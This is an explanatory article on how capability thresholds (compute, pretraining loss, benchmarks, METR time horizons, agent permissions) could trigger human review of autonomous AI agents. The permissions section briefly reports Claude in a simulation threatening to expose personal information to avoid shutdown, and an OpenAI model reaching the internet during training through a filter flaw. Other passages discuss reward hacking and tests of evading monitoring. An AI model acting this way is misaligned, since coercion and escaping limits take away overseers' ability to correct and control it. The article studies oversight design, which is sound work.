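# Capability thresholds that trigger mandatory human review of autonomous AI agents

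## What does it mean for a capability threshold to trigger human review?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which a stated duty begins. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and the governments that oversee them, use these thresholds to decide in advance when a system needs more care. When the duty is human review, the rule is roughly that once an AI agent can do X, people with the authority to stop it or send it back must examine it before it goes further.

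Any such rule has three parts: a measurable ability, a threshold for that ability, and a duty that applies once the threshold is reached. In Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy (2023), the ability was autonomous self-replication in the laboratory, the threshold was a 50% success rate on a list of tasks, and the duty was to adopt stricter security and deployment measures. A company can be required to tighten security without being required to conduct human review, and vice versa.

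A learner who passes a driving test gains permission to drive, but an agent that reaches a capability threshold loses permission to proceed, at least until a person has reviewed it. The agent's developer therefore has some reason to hope for a low score.

### Agents, and what they can and tend to do

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and a control program that lets it pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. A chatbot asked for help with a parcel that never came drafts a complaint, while an agent given the same request opens the shop's website, finds the order, fills in the refund form and checks for an email reply the next day.

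A model's scaffold, which some researchers call a harness, is the code, prompts and tools around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a calculator, which makes a model better at mathematics without changing the model itself. *SIA* (2026), which describes a self-improving system, lists less visible parts, such as the fixed text that frames every task and the code that routes the model's requests to the right tool.

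Changing an agent's scaffold can change what the agent can do. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) kept the model fixed and altered only the guidance and control around it. Performance on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark improved, although the new scaffold supplied no facts about the tasks and no general-purpose tools. An agent can therefore cross a capability threshold when nobody has trained a new model, and a rule that covers only new models will miss it. Scaffolds are also typically faster to change than models, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out.

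Capability is what a system can do, and propensity is what it tends to do. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) draws the distinction in nearly the same words and supplies test questions for 28 propensities, including risk aversion. A driving test shows whether a learner can keep to the speed limit, which is a capability. It reveals little about whether she will keep to it on an empty road at midnight, which is a propensity. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers also separates the two. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must consider a model's propensities as well as its capabilities, including any tendency to hallucinate, or make things up.

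A capability threshold is based on what an agent can do, regardless of what it is inclined to do. Crossing one means the agent is capable enough for its inclinations to matter, but doesn't show that it is dangerous. A large part of the reviewer's job is to find out what those inclinations are.

A capability threshold may be based on a risk threshold, which is a limit on the probability and severity of harm. Under US aviation guidance, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) explains how a developer could work from a limit like that to a capability threshold. The developer first decides how much risk is acceptable, then maps the routes by which a model could lead to the harm, and sets the capability threshold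 at the point where the estimated risk would pass the limit. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable, whereas aviation has a long record of flights to draw on. The paper therefore advises companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

### Three jobs with one name

"Human review" can mean three very different jobs: approving a single action, approving an agent or its design before anyone uses it, or examining a developer's whole case for safety.

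A threshold can trigger review of a single action. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes an arrangement in which the user acts as an approver. The agent works alone until it gets stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential, and then it waits for a yes or a no. The approver sees the proposed action and whatever context the screen provides, and can stop that action, but does not see how the agent works or what it will propose later. The essay also raises two difficulties. Users who lose interest start to approve everything, and the agent has to recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to ask about.

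Design approval happens earlier, before the agent is put into use. The reviewer examines the whole agent, including its model, prompts, tools and test results, and can keep it out of use. The same essay proposes a version called an autonomy certificate. A developer gives an outside body a working agent and evidence of how it behaves towards users. The outside body runs its own private tests and certifies how independently the agent may operate, but nobody in this arrangement monitors the agent afterwards. The certificate covers one set of specifications in one environment. If the developer adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, the certificate lapses and the developer must apply again, though a minor change could go through faster.

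A safety case, which is broader still, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. Its reviewers read the developer's reasoning and test results, and may also examine how the company is run, including its staff's incentives. They can delay a release or even a training run, but they will probably never see an individual action and may not see most individual agents.

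Each job also has a strong form, in which the reviewer has a veto, and a weak form, in which the reviewer can only comment and the developer is free to carry on. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), which came out of a series of scientists' meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety, includes both. Its signatories want states to mandate independent audits before deployment, with enough access to a developer's staff, systems and records to check its claims. This is the weak form, because the auditors only report what they find. For models above an "early-warning" level of capability, the signatories suggest that states could also give independent experts a veto by requiring them to approve the safety case before any more training or deployment.

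Only the strong form counts as human review under the rule, but intermediate cases are hard to classify. At the highest level of autonomy in the Knight Institute essay, the user is an observer who can only read the agent's activity log and press an emergency off-switch. The off-switch is a crude veto because the observer cannot use it to reject one step and let the rest proceed. Acting on a small doubt therefore means stopping all of the agent's work.

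### Where the rule comes from

The threshold half of the rule dates from September 2023, when Anthropic published its policy. A week later, the evaluation group now called METR set out the general idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Such a policy specifies what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would have to stop until the protections improve. METR wanted each policy to cover the dangerous capabilities that set the limit, the protections the developer needs, the tests that give early warning, what the developer will do if a model passes the limit, and how others can hold the developer accountable. People outside the company appear mainly under that last heading, where they can verify and criticise but have no veto.

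A year later, the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) stated the idea most plainly. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not ready. In the article's example, a model that could walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction must have safeguards so that no determined user can get such help from it and no terrorist group is likely to steal it. Because most tests are easier than the real task, the commitment can include a buffer that requires safeguards once tests show the model is getting close to the capability. Part of the appeal is political, since people who expect dangerous AI next year can sign the same conditional promise as people who never expect it. By the time the article appeared, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published frameworks along these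 lines, and sixteen companies had said they would produce something similar.

These commitments were mostly to adopt safeguards. The demand for human approval came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which met in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that 24 technical and governance experts signed a statement on red lines there. The signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page on the research organisation FAR.AI's site. The first red line in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that can copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The statement extends this to creating new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

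The statement leaves open what counts as approval, including who gives it, what that person must have seen, and whether one approval covers a single change or a year of changes. Any of the three jobs described above might satisfy it, and so might a manager starting the agent on Monday and not checking its work until Friday.

Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful human approval "remain unclear". They brought 20 experts together for two days to work on the risks of AI systems that develop other AI systems. One of the resulting recommendations comes close to supplying those criteria: developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how their systems are trained and tested, even after AI agents have taken over much of the work, and should not let AI systems judge the safety evidence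 without a compelling reason to trust them. On that view, approval from someone who does not understand the system is worth little. But the group did not turn this into a test for approvals, and they called their own two thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action".

### When nobody designed the agent

Automated search makes the missing definition hard to ignore. An automated search is a program that repeatedly generates candidate agents, scores them and keeps the best. In a typical round, the program has a language model write a changed version of an existing agent, tests it on a set of tasks and keeps it for later rounds to build on if it scores well. The search is evolutionary when candidates descend from earlier ones by variation and selection. People used to take part in this loop. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules, owed much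 of its success to a user who interpreted the output and removed bad ideas by hand, according to Ren and colleagues. They describe current work as aiming for improvement with minimal human input or none. People still write the search program and choose the scoring method, but no person designed the resulting agent, so there may be nobody who can explain why it works the way it does.

Suppose a company uses such a search to improve the agent that writes its software. The search keeps the same model and varies only the scaffold. It produces 2,000 candidate agents a day, and the company has four people to review them.

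The four reviewers, working eight hours each, have 1,920 minutes a day, which is less than a minute per candidate. If reviewing a design properly takes 20 minutes, they can review 96 candidates a day, or about 5%. A capability threshold is meant to reduce this workload by requiring human review only for candidates above it. If 1% of candidates cross the threshold, each reviewer has five a day and can spend an hour and a half on each. If 10% cross it, the time per candidate falls to under ten minutes. The share is likely to rise because the search keeps the most capable candidates and builds on them while the threshold stays fixed.

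The workload also depends on what the company means by human approval. If the program scores 2,000 candidate designs a day and each takes 40 actions during scoring, reviewers could have to approve 80,000 actions, 2,000 designs, or a single safety case for the whole search.

Unless the company pauses the search during review, a candidate queued on Monday morning may have several generations of descendants by the time a reviewer rejects it on Tuesday afternoon. Someone then has to decide what to do with those descendants.

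## What should the threshold measure?

Developers want to limit harm, but they set thresholds on things they can measure. Deriving a capability threshold from a limit on harm takes some arithmetic and a lot of guessing. Suppose that 100 people a year attempt a certain serious cyberattack, that one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, and that a government will tolerate one success every fifty years. That limit allows 0.02 successes a year, or one in every 5,000 attempts. The capability threshold is then the point where an AI agent's help doubles an attacker's chance of success. But if 1,000 people a year attempt the attack, the expected number of successes already exceeds the limit without AI, and the calculation gives no threshold.

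In practice, developers tend to define thresholds by naming the dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which a company lists in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical skills to make weapons of mass destruction. To test for such an ability, a company can have novices attempt a simulated version of the task with and without the model, then compare their success rates. The European code of practice also bases its risk tiers on a model's capabilities. It adds a safety margin to allow for uncertainty, later gains in capability and the limits of the assessment itself (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*, 2026).

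Tests like these are slow, and they cover only the dangers someone has thought of. A more general measure could stand in for them if it rose with the danger, gave warning early enough for a review to matter, and was hard to fake.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know the figure roughly before training begins, earlier than any test can give a result. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10²⁶ operations to define the frontier models subject to safety duties, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

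That threshold now misses many of the models it was meant to catch. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reported. Some of them were among the most capable models when they came out. Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

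Developers can get under a compute threshold without cheating if algorithms become more efficient. If they became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need about a tenth of that in two years. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, said that relying on the higher figure had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. A lower threshold would cover more models until efficiency gains brought the most advanced models below it too.

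Training compute also doesn't measure what an agent gains from changes to its scaffold. The hypothetical company in the last section used a search to rewrite its agent's scaffold 2,000 times a day while the model stayed the same. Each candidate has the same training compute as the agent it came from, even if it can do much more.

### How well a model predicts text

OpenAI wants the industry to look at what the training produced. A large model first learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This stage is called pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards: the model practises tasks such as writing code and is rewarded for doing well. Perplexity measures the result of the first stage. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the token that actually came next at position i, its log-perplexity over N tokens is

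−(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N).

Lower log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss, is better. The formula uses natural logarithms, so a log-perplexity of 0.99 means the model's predictions are on average about as uncertain as an even choice among 2.7 tokens, and 0.76 corresponds to 2.1 tokens.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave figures measured on the company's own code. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, was at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91. At around 0.76, models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects another set of transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be. This is the best argument for the measure, because a threshold on perplexity could trigger a review before anyone knew which ability to test for. He proposed common limits that developers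 would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, call for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. They favour basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, and think passing the first should depend on whether people can still monitor the model. A columnist pointed out in Infobae's *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) that the proposal includes no number, deadline or referee.

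The missing number matters because there may be little time to agree on it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times faster than before. According to 凤凰网, an unreleased OpenAI model had reached 0.732 in November. At 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about eleven weeks later.

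Kaplan replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he called pretraining loss an excellent research tool, but one with three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The plainest is that it takes no account of reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's figures with scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. 凤凰网 gives the numbers:

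| Model | Log-perplexity (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost identical losses, even though their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

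Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the loss figure. A developer could alter the last phase of pretraining, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text diverge from that of the training text. Any of these can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the developer would lose nothing, whereas getting a worse capability score would require it to weaken its product or lie.

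Kaplan's third point is that a limit on pretraining alone would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score by illegitimate means. He also offered some evidence, which this argument does not depend on, that bigger pretrained models behave better. Across four recent Claude models, an automated measure of misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. He called this evidence preliminary, and it is weak because it covers only four models from one company, and the largest also showed the most awareness of being tested.

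Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 900, but one splits it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, they score 0.9 and 0.6. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, but the companies would still need a test text that none of them had trained on.

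Pachocki had conceded much of this in his original post, including that the measure doesn't capture later training. Kaplan would keep pretraining loss as an early warning and add capability scores after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. OpenAI also wants "other evaluations", so the two companies' positions are closer than the exchange suggests. Perplexity wouldn't help either company much in sorting agents, because every agent built on the same pretrained model has the same perplexity.

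### Test scores and the length of tasks

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, measure what an agent can do more directly, but they become less useful as models approach the maximum score. When the multiple-choice exam MMLU appeared in 2020, the best model scored 43.9%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. By 2023, GPT-4 had reached 86.4%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and a threshold set at 95% would never trigger a review. An index that combines many benchmarks avoids this problem because new tests can replace those that no longer distinguish between models.

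A capability score can be measured only once a model exists, and it matters a great deal which model is tested. In November 2026, Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's index, while Claude Fable 5.2, the best model it had released, scored 179.4. The internal model was already in use inside the company, so a rule that applied only from public release would not have covered it.

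*Understanding AI Benchmarks* notes that the score also depends on the settings, the scaffold and the scoring method, and its author bets that small changes to each would reorder the top five models on most benchmarks. A company hoping to stay under a threshold could therefore test with a plain scaffold and a small thinking budget, report the result truthfully, and release the model to customers who build better scaffolds for it. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, warned in a call for research proposals that if-then commitments rely on accurate evaluations, and that evaluations were not on track to fill that role.

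The length of task an agent can complete alone, measured by how long a skilled person would take, is easier to interpret than an index. Its trend also gives some warning of what agents will be able to do. In April 2025 Clymer and colleagues extended the trend and found that agents might handle a full working week of software engineering by early 2027, though they cautioned that results on short tasks may not predict results on long ones. But task length has become hard to measure for the most capable agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the top of what METR could measure without new tasks.

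Some of the worst things an agent can do are quick. Deleting a customer database takes seconds, so an agent that can manage only ten-minute tasks can still do it.

### AI's part in AI research

The scientists who met in Beijing were worried about AI systems that improve AI systems. As Anthropic points out, benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, so measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies.

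Clymer and colleagues proposed two thresholds. The first is met when AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering". They define this by lost productivity rather than by the share of work automated. A laboratory has crossed the threshold if doing without AI agents in its software research and development would reduce its productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. This work includes security engineering, building infrastructure and running machine-learning experiments.

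This avoids a problem with measuring shares of the work. If an agent writes 90% of a laboratory's code and people write the difficult 10%, it is hard to say who did most of the work. Asking what the laboratory would lose is better, but no company will run the experiment, so somebody has to estimate both losses. Both also change over time. If agents come to do nearly all the coding while a few people decide what to build, losing the agents would be a disaster, but so would losing half of those people, and the laboratory might still judge itself to be under the threshold. As practical signs, Clymer and colleagues suggest looking at how much code agents write unaided, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how useful technical staff find them. The developer supplies all of this evidence, and a company that wanted a low figure could get one by counting any code a person had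 glanced at as human work.

The second threshold concerns what the research could lead to. It is met when AI agents can rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities with little compute and little human assistance. Each part has its own definition:

- "Rapidly" means quickly, for example within a year.
- "Catastrophic capabilities" are enough to disrupt key government institutions or cause tens of millions of deaths.
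- "Little compute" is less than 100 times what developers at the frontier use for training at the time.
- "Little human assistance" is no more than a handful of people with generic technical skills could give.

The compute condition is there to identify improvement that comes mainly from better software, which a thief or an escaped system might be able to continue elsewhere, though a hundred times the compute of a frontier training run may sound like a lot. Clymer and colleagues say that the second threshold may be higher than the first, and that AI may never cross it if improvement through software alone, with limited compute, is impossible. The second threshold is also very hard to observe, because the only direct demonstration would be the event it is meant to prevent.

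Clymer and colleagues offered both thresholds as communication tools, not as triggers. Using the first as a trigger would require deciding who makes the estimate and how much error is acceptable.

The speed of AI progress is a related measure that does not require anyone to divide up the credit. But a laboratory could hand most of its engineering to agents without progressing much faster, so speed is not a substitute for the share of work. *My picture of the present in AI*, an estimate from earlier in 2026, put the gain in engineering speed at 1.6 times but the gain in overall progress at only 1.15 to 1.2 times, because progress also depends on research ideas, experiments and computing power.

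The speed of AI progress takes time to measure because a change of pace shows up only over several models. The result also depends on the measure used. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, while METR's measure of task length shows a 40% acceleration in October of that year. Even a clear jump may have an ordinary explanation. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that a jump in Anthropic's results might simply have come from the company catching up or spending unusually heavily on one round of training. OpenAI attributes most of its 2026 acceleration to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation.

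These measures are suited to triggering the broadest kind of review, which examines a developer's whole safety case. They can show that a laboratory is changing faster than its overseers can follow, but not which of its agents to review. They also miss dangerous agents that have nothing to do with AI research.

### Access and permissions

The quantities discussed so far describe ability or its results. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that an agent's autonomy is separate from its ability, and that developers can choose how much autonomy to give it. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Besides the approver and the observer, the essay describes three roles in which the user does more. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help, a collaborator shares the work, and a consultant gives advice when asked. The same model,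 with the same tools and task, can run at any of the five levels these roles define.

The essay also separates autonomy from the range of tools an agent can use. An agent that runs all day unsupervised with only a calculator is highly autonomous, though it can do very little. An agent with many tools can do much more, but it has little autonomy if it keeps stopping for feedback.

If autonomy is a choice, there is a good case for tying review to that choice. An agent can spend only the money it has access to, and whom it could hurt depends on where the developer has deployed it. Permissions also give early warning, because someone has to grant them before the agent can use them. A model's maker often can't judge the danger in advance. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that some risks arise only once a model is part of a particular agent with particular tools in a particular setting.

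A capability threshold can overlook an agent that does damage through ordinary business decisions. Gardhouse and colleagues describe a vending machine experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude found suppliers and adjusted the stock competently, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to anyone who pushed. A later version, installed at *The Wall Street Journal*, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Few people would have called this agent dangerously capable, but it did damage because it could set prices and spend money.

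Permissions describe what an agent is supposed to be able to do, which may differ from what it can do. On 20 September 2026, a flaw in the network filters let an internal OpenAI model connect to the internet during training, although a list of its permissions would have shown no internet access. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models and did not resume training for 11 days, according to Infobae.

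An agent can also do harm without exceeding its permissions. In another Anthropic experiment, this time a simulation, Claude had access to a company's internal emails and a broad goal to pursue. It read that management planned to shut it down, found personal information in the same emails, and threatened to reveal that information unless management cancelled the shutdown. Many office assistants can read email, but the access was dangerous here because Claude could see how the information could be used.

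Permissions are also easy to split among agents. An agent that can't make payments may be able to instruct one that can, and reviewers who assess each agent separately will find nothing wrong with either.

So the case for basing the threshold on permissions is strong for weak agents and gets weaker as agents improve. The list of permissions is a fair guide to the harm an agent could do if the agent can't get around a network filter, but if it can, the list's accuracy depends on how good the filter is.

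### Putting ability and access together

A trigger can use both. Suppose a company draws an ability line at software tasks that take a skilled person a full working day, completed at least half the time. It draws an access line at being able to spend money, change live systems, start training runs or contact outsiders without asking. Both lines are invented for the example. Four agents then sort as follows:

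| Agent | Over the ability line? | Over the access line? | What people review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice sorter that reads and files documents | No | No | Nothing in advance; automated monitoring only |
| Refund agent that pays customers | No | Yes | Each refund above a set amount |
| Coding agent in a sealed test environment | Yes | No | The agent's design and the seal, before it runs |
| The same coding agent, able to start training runs | Yes | Yes | The design, and then each training run |

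The company still has to decide whether crossing one line is enough to trigger a review. If the rule requires both, only the last agent gets a review, and the refund agent could repeat the vending machine's mistakes with larger sums. If either line is enough, three of the four agents need some human attention. That takes more work, but the amount varies by agent. Checking a large refund might take a minute, while examining the coding agent's design could take days.

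People will be most tempted to skip reviewing the sealed coding agent, because it supposedly can't affect anything. OpenAI's model was in much the same position in September. Reviewing the agent makes sense if reviewers spend much of their time checking the seal and repeat the review whenever the agent becomes markedly more capable.

In an automated search, every candidate normally runs in the same sealed environment with the same access, so only ability can help decide which of the 2,000 a day deserve attention. Access becomes relevant when the company connects a candidate to live systems, which happens much less often and which a person can be required to approve.

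## How can an agent be tested against a threshold?

A company that sorts agents by ability needs a score for each one and an estimate of how wrong that score might be, because people will use the score to decide whether to stop an agent.

The best-known candidate is the task-length measure from the last section, which METR calls the time horizon and usually reports at a 50% success rate. METR introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), when OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. A two-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent usually finishes them several times faster.

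### From timed tasks to a curve

METR first times people on the tasks, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and gives them self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timing, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking the task.

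METR then chooses a scaffold for the model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks to remove failures unrelated to ability. It runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set, for a total of roughly 1,000 runs. Software and people then check for reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure. Reviewers rescore the runs where they find it. All this takes at least one to two weeks.

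Finally, METR fits an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, to the agent's successes and failures. The curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length, which means it treats the step from one hour to two like the step from ten hours to twenty:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the probability of success on a task of length t, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half whatever the value of b. Each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^b.

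### What a 12-hour horizon predicts

Two horizons for the same agent are enough to work out b. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The 80% horizon was only 1 hour 10 minutes, a figure that appears in Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*. In minutes, the second figure gives

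0.8 = 1 / (1 + (70/720)^b), so (70/720)^b = 0.25, and b = ln 0.25 / ln(70/720) ≈ 0.59.

For a four-hour task, t/h is one third. Raising that to the power 0.59 gives about 0.52, so the predicted chance of success is 1/1.52, or 66%. The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Length of task for a skilled person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 66% |
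| 8 hours | 56% |
| 12 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 33% |

The curve is very flat, so an agent with a 12-hour horizon still fails one in five tasks that take a person little more than an hour. The agent would just cross the hypothetical ability threshold from the last section, which was completing a full working day's task at least half the time. If the company had required 80% success instead, the agent's horizon would have been about seven times too short.

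The success rate a test should look for depends on the harm. Someone who relies on an agent's work wants a high rate. But if the worry is that an agent will break out of its test environment, one success may be enough to cause harm. An agent with a 10% chance of escaping per attempt has an 88% chance of escaping at least once in 20 independent attempts.

Real attempts at the same task are not fully independent. METR looked at GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An agent can therefore be reliable at a dangerous task whose length is close to its 50% horizon. Anyone using the horizon as a trigger should also look at the tasks used to measure it.

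The curve is least reliable at its ends. For Opus 4.6, it gives a 99% horizon of about 20 seconds, which is not a reliable estimate. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and because a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs. They found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Getting from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI system than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Thresholds at 3 and 30 minutes would therefore trigger review at nearly the same time.

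A few results can also shift the whole fitted curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes, although it succeeded on nearly 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours. *How to game the METR plot* explains that it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and those failures pulled the curve below the model's actual results on shorter tasks. The post objects to drawing large conclusions from "just 14 samples".

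### A line at 20 hours

METR publishes each horizon with a 95% interval. To calculate it, METR picks tasks at random from its own set, recalculates the horizon, and repeats this many times. The interval contains the middle 95% of the results. It shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks happened to be in the set, but it doesn't reveal a fault that all the tasks share. METR (2026) gave the figures for Claude Opus 4.5 in January, and Cotra gave those for Opus 4.6. METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May.

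| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

Suppose a rule requires human review once an agent's horizon reaches 20 hours. If the rule uses the upper end of the interval, Opus 4.5 and both later models trigger a review. If it uses the lower end, none of the three does. If it uses the central estimate, the first two don't trigger a review, and Mythos Preview might or might not, because "at least 16 hours" could mean 17 or 30.

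The test result for Mythos Preview is too uncertain to show whether the model's true horizon exceeds 20 hours. As a rough calculation, assume the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as wide as the published interval. The chance that the true horizon exceeds 20 hours is then about a third if the curve is centred on 16 hours, and a little over a half if it is centred on the interval's midpoint of about 22 hours. A company that wanted to release the model and a regulator that wanted to hold it back could both cite the same test in support.

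METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the strongest models. In March, its set had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours (METR, 2026). When METR enlarged the set in January, only 5 of its 31 long tasks had been timed with people, and the rest had estimated times (METR, 2026). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that if a model solves nearly all of the hardest tasks, the results put no clear upper limit on its ability. METR's David Rein told Lee that the measurement was "extremely noisy", and METR now marks any measurement above 16 hours on that set as unreliable.

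By November, frontier models were well past 20 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's new results from a set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months, citing The Information for both figures.

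METR also added tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent can therefore far exceed a threshold based on checkable tasks while falling well short of one based on judgement.

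Agents do worse at real work as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded unaided on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. The curve for Opus 4.6, a model from early in the year, predicts 66% at four hours. The type of work mattered as much as its length. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

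In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times longer. This is a serious objection to using the chart to forecast how much work agents will take over, but a weaker one to using it as a safety trigger. A reviewer wants to know what an agent can do under favorable conditions, and an overestimate leads to a review that may be unnecessary.

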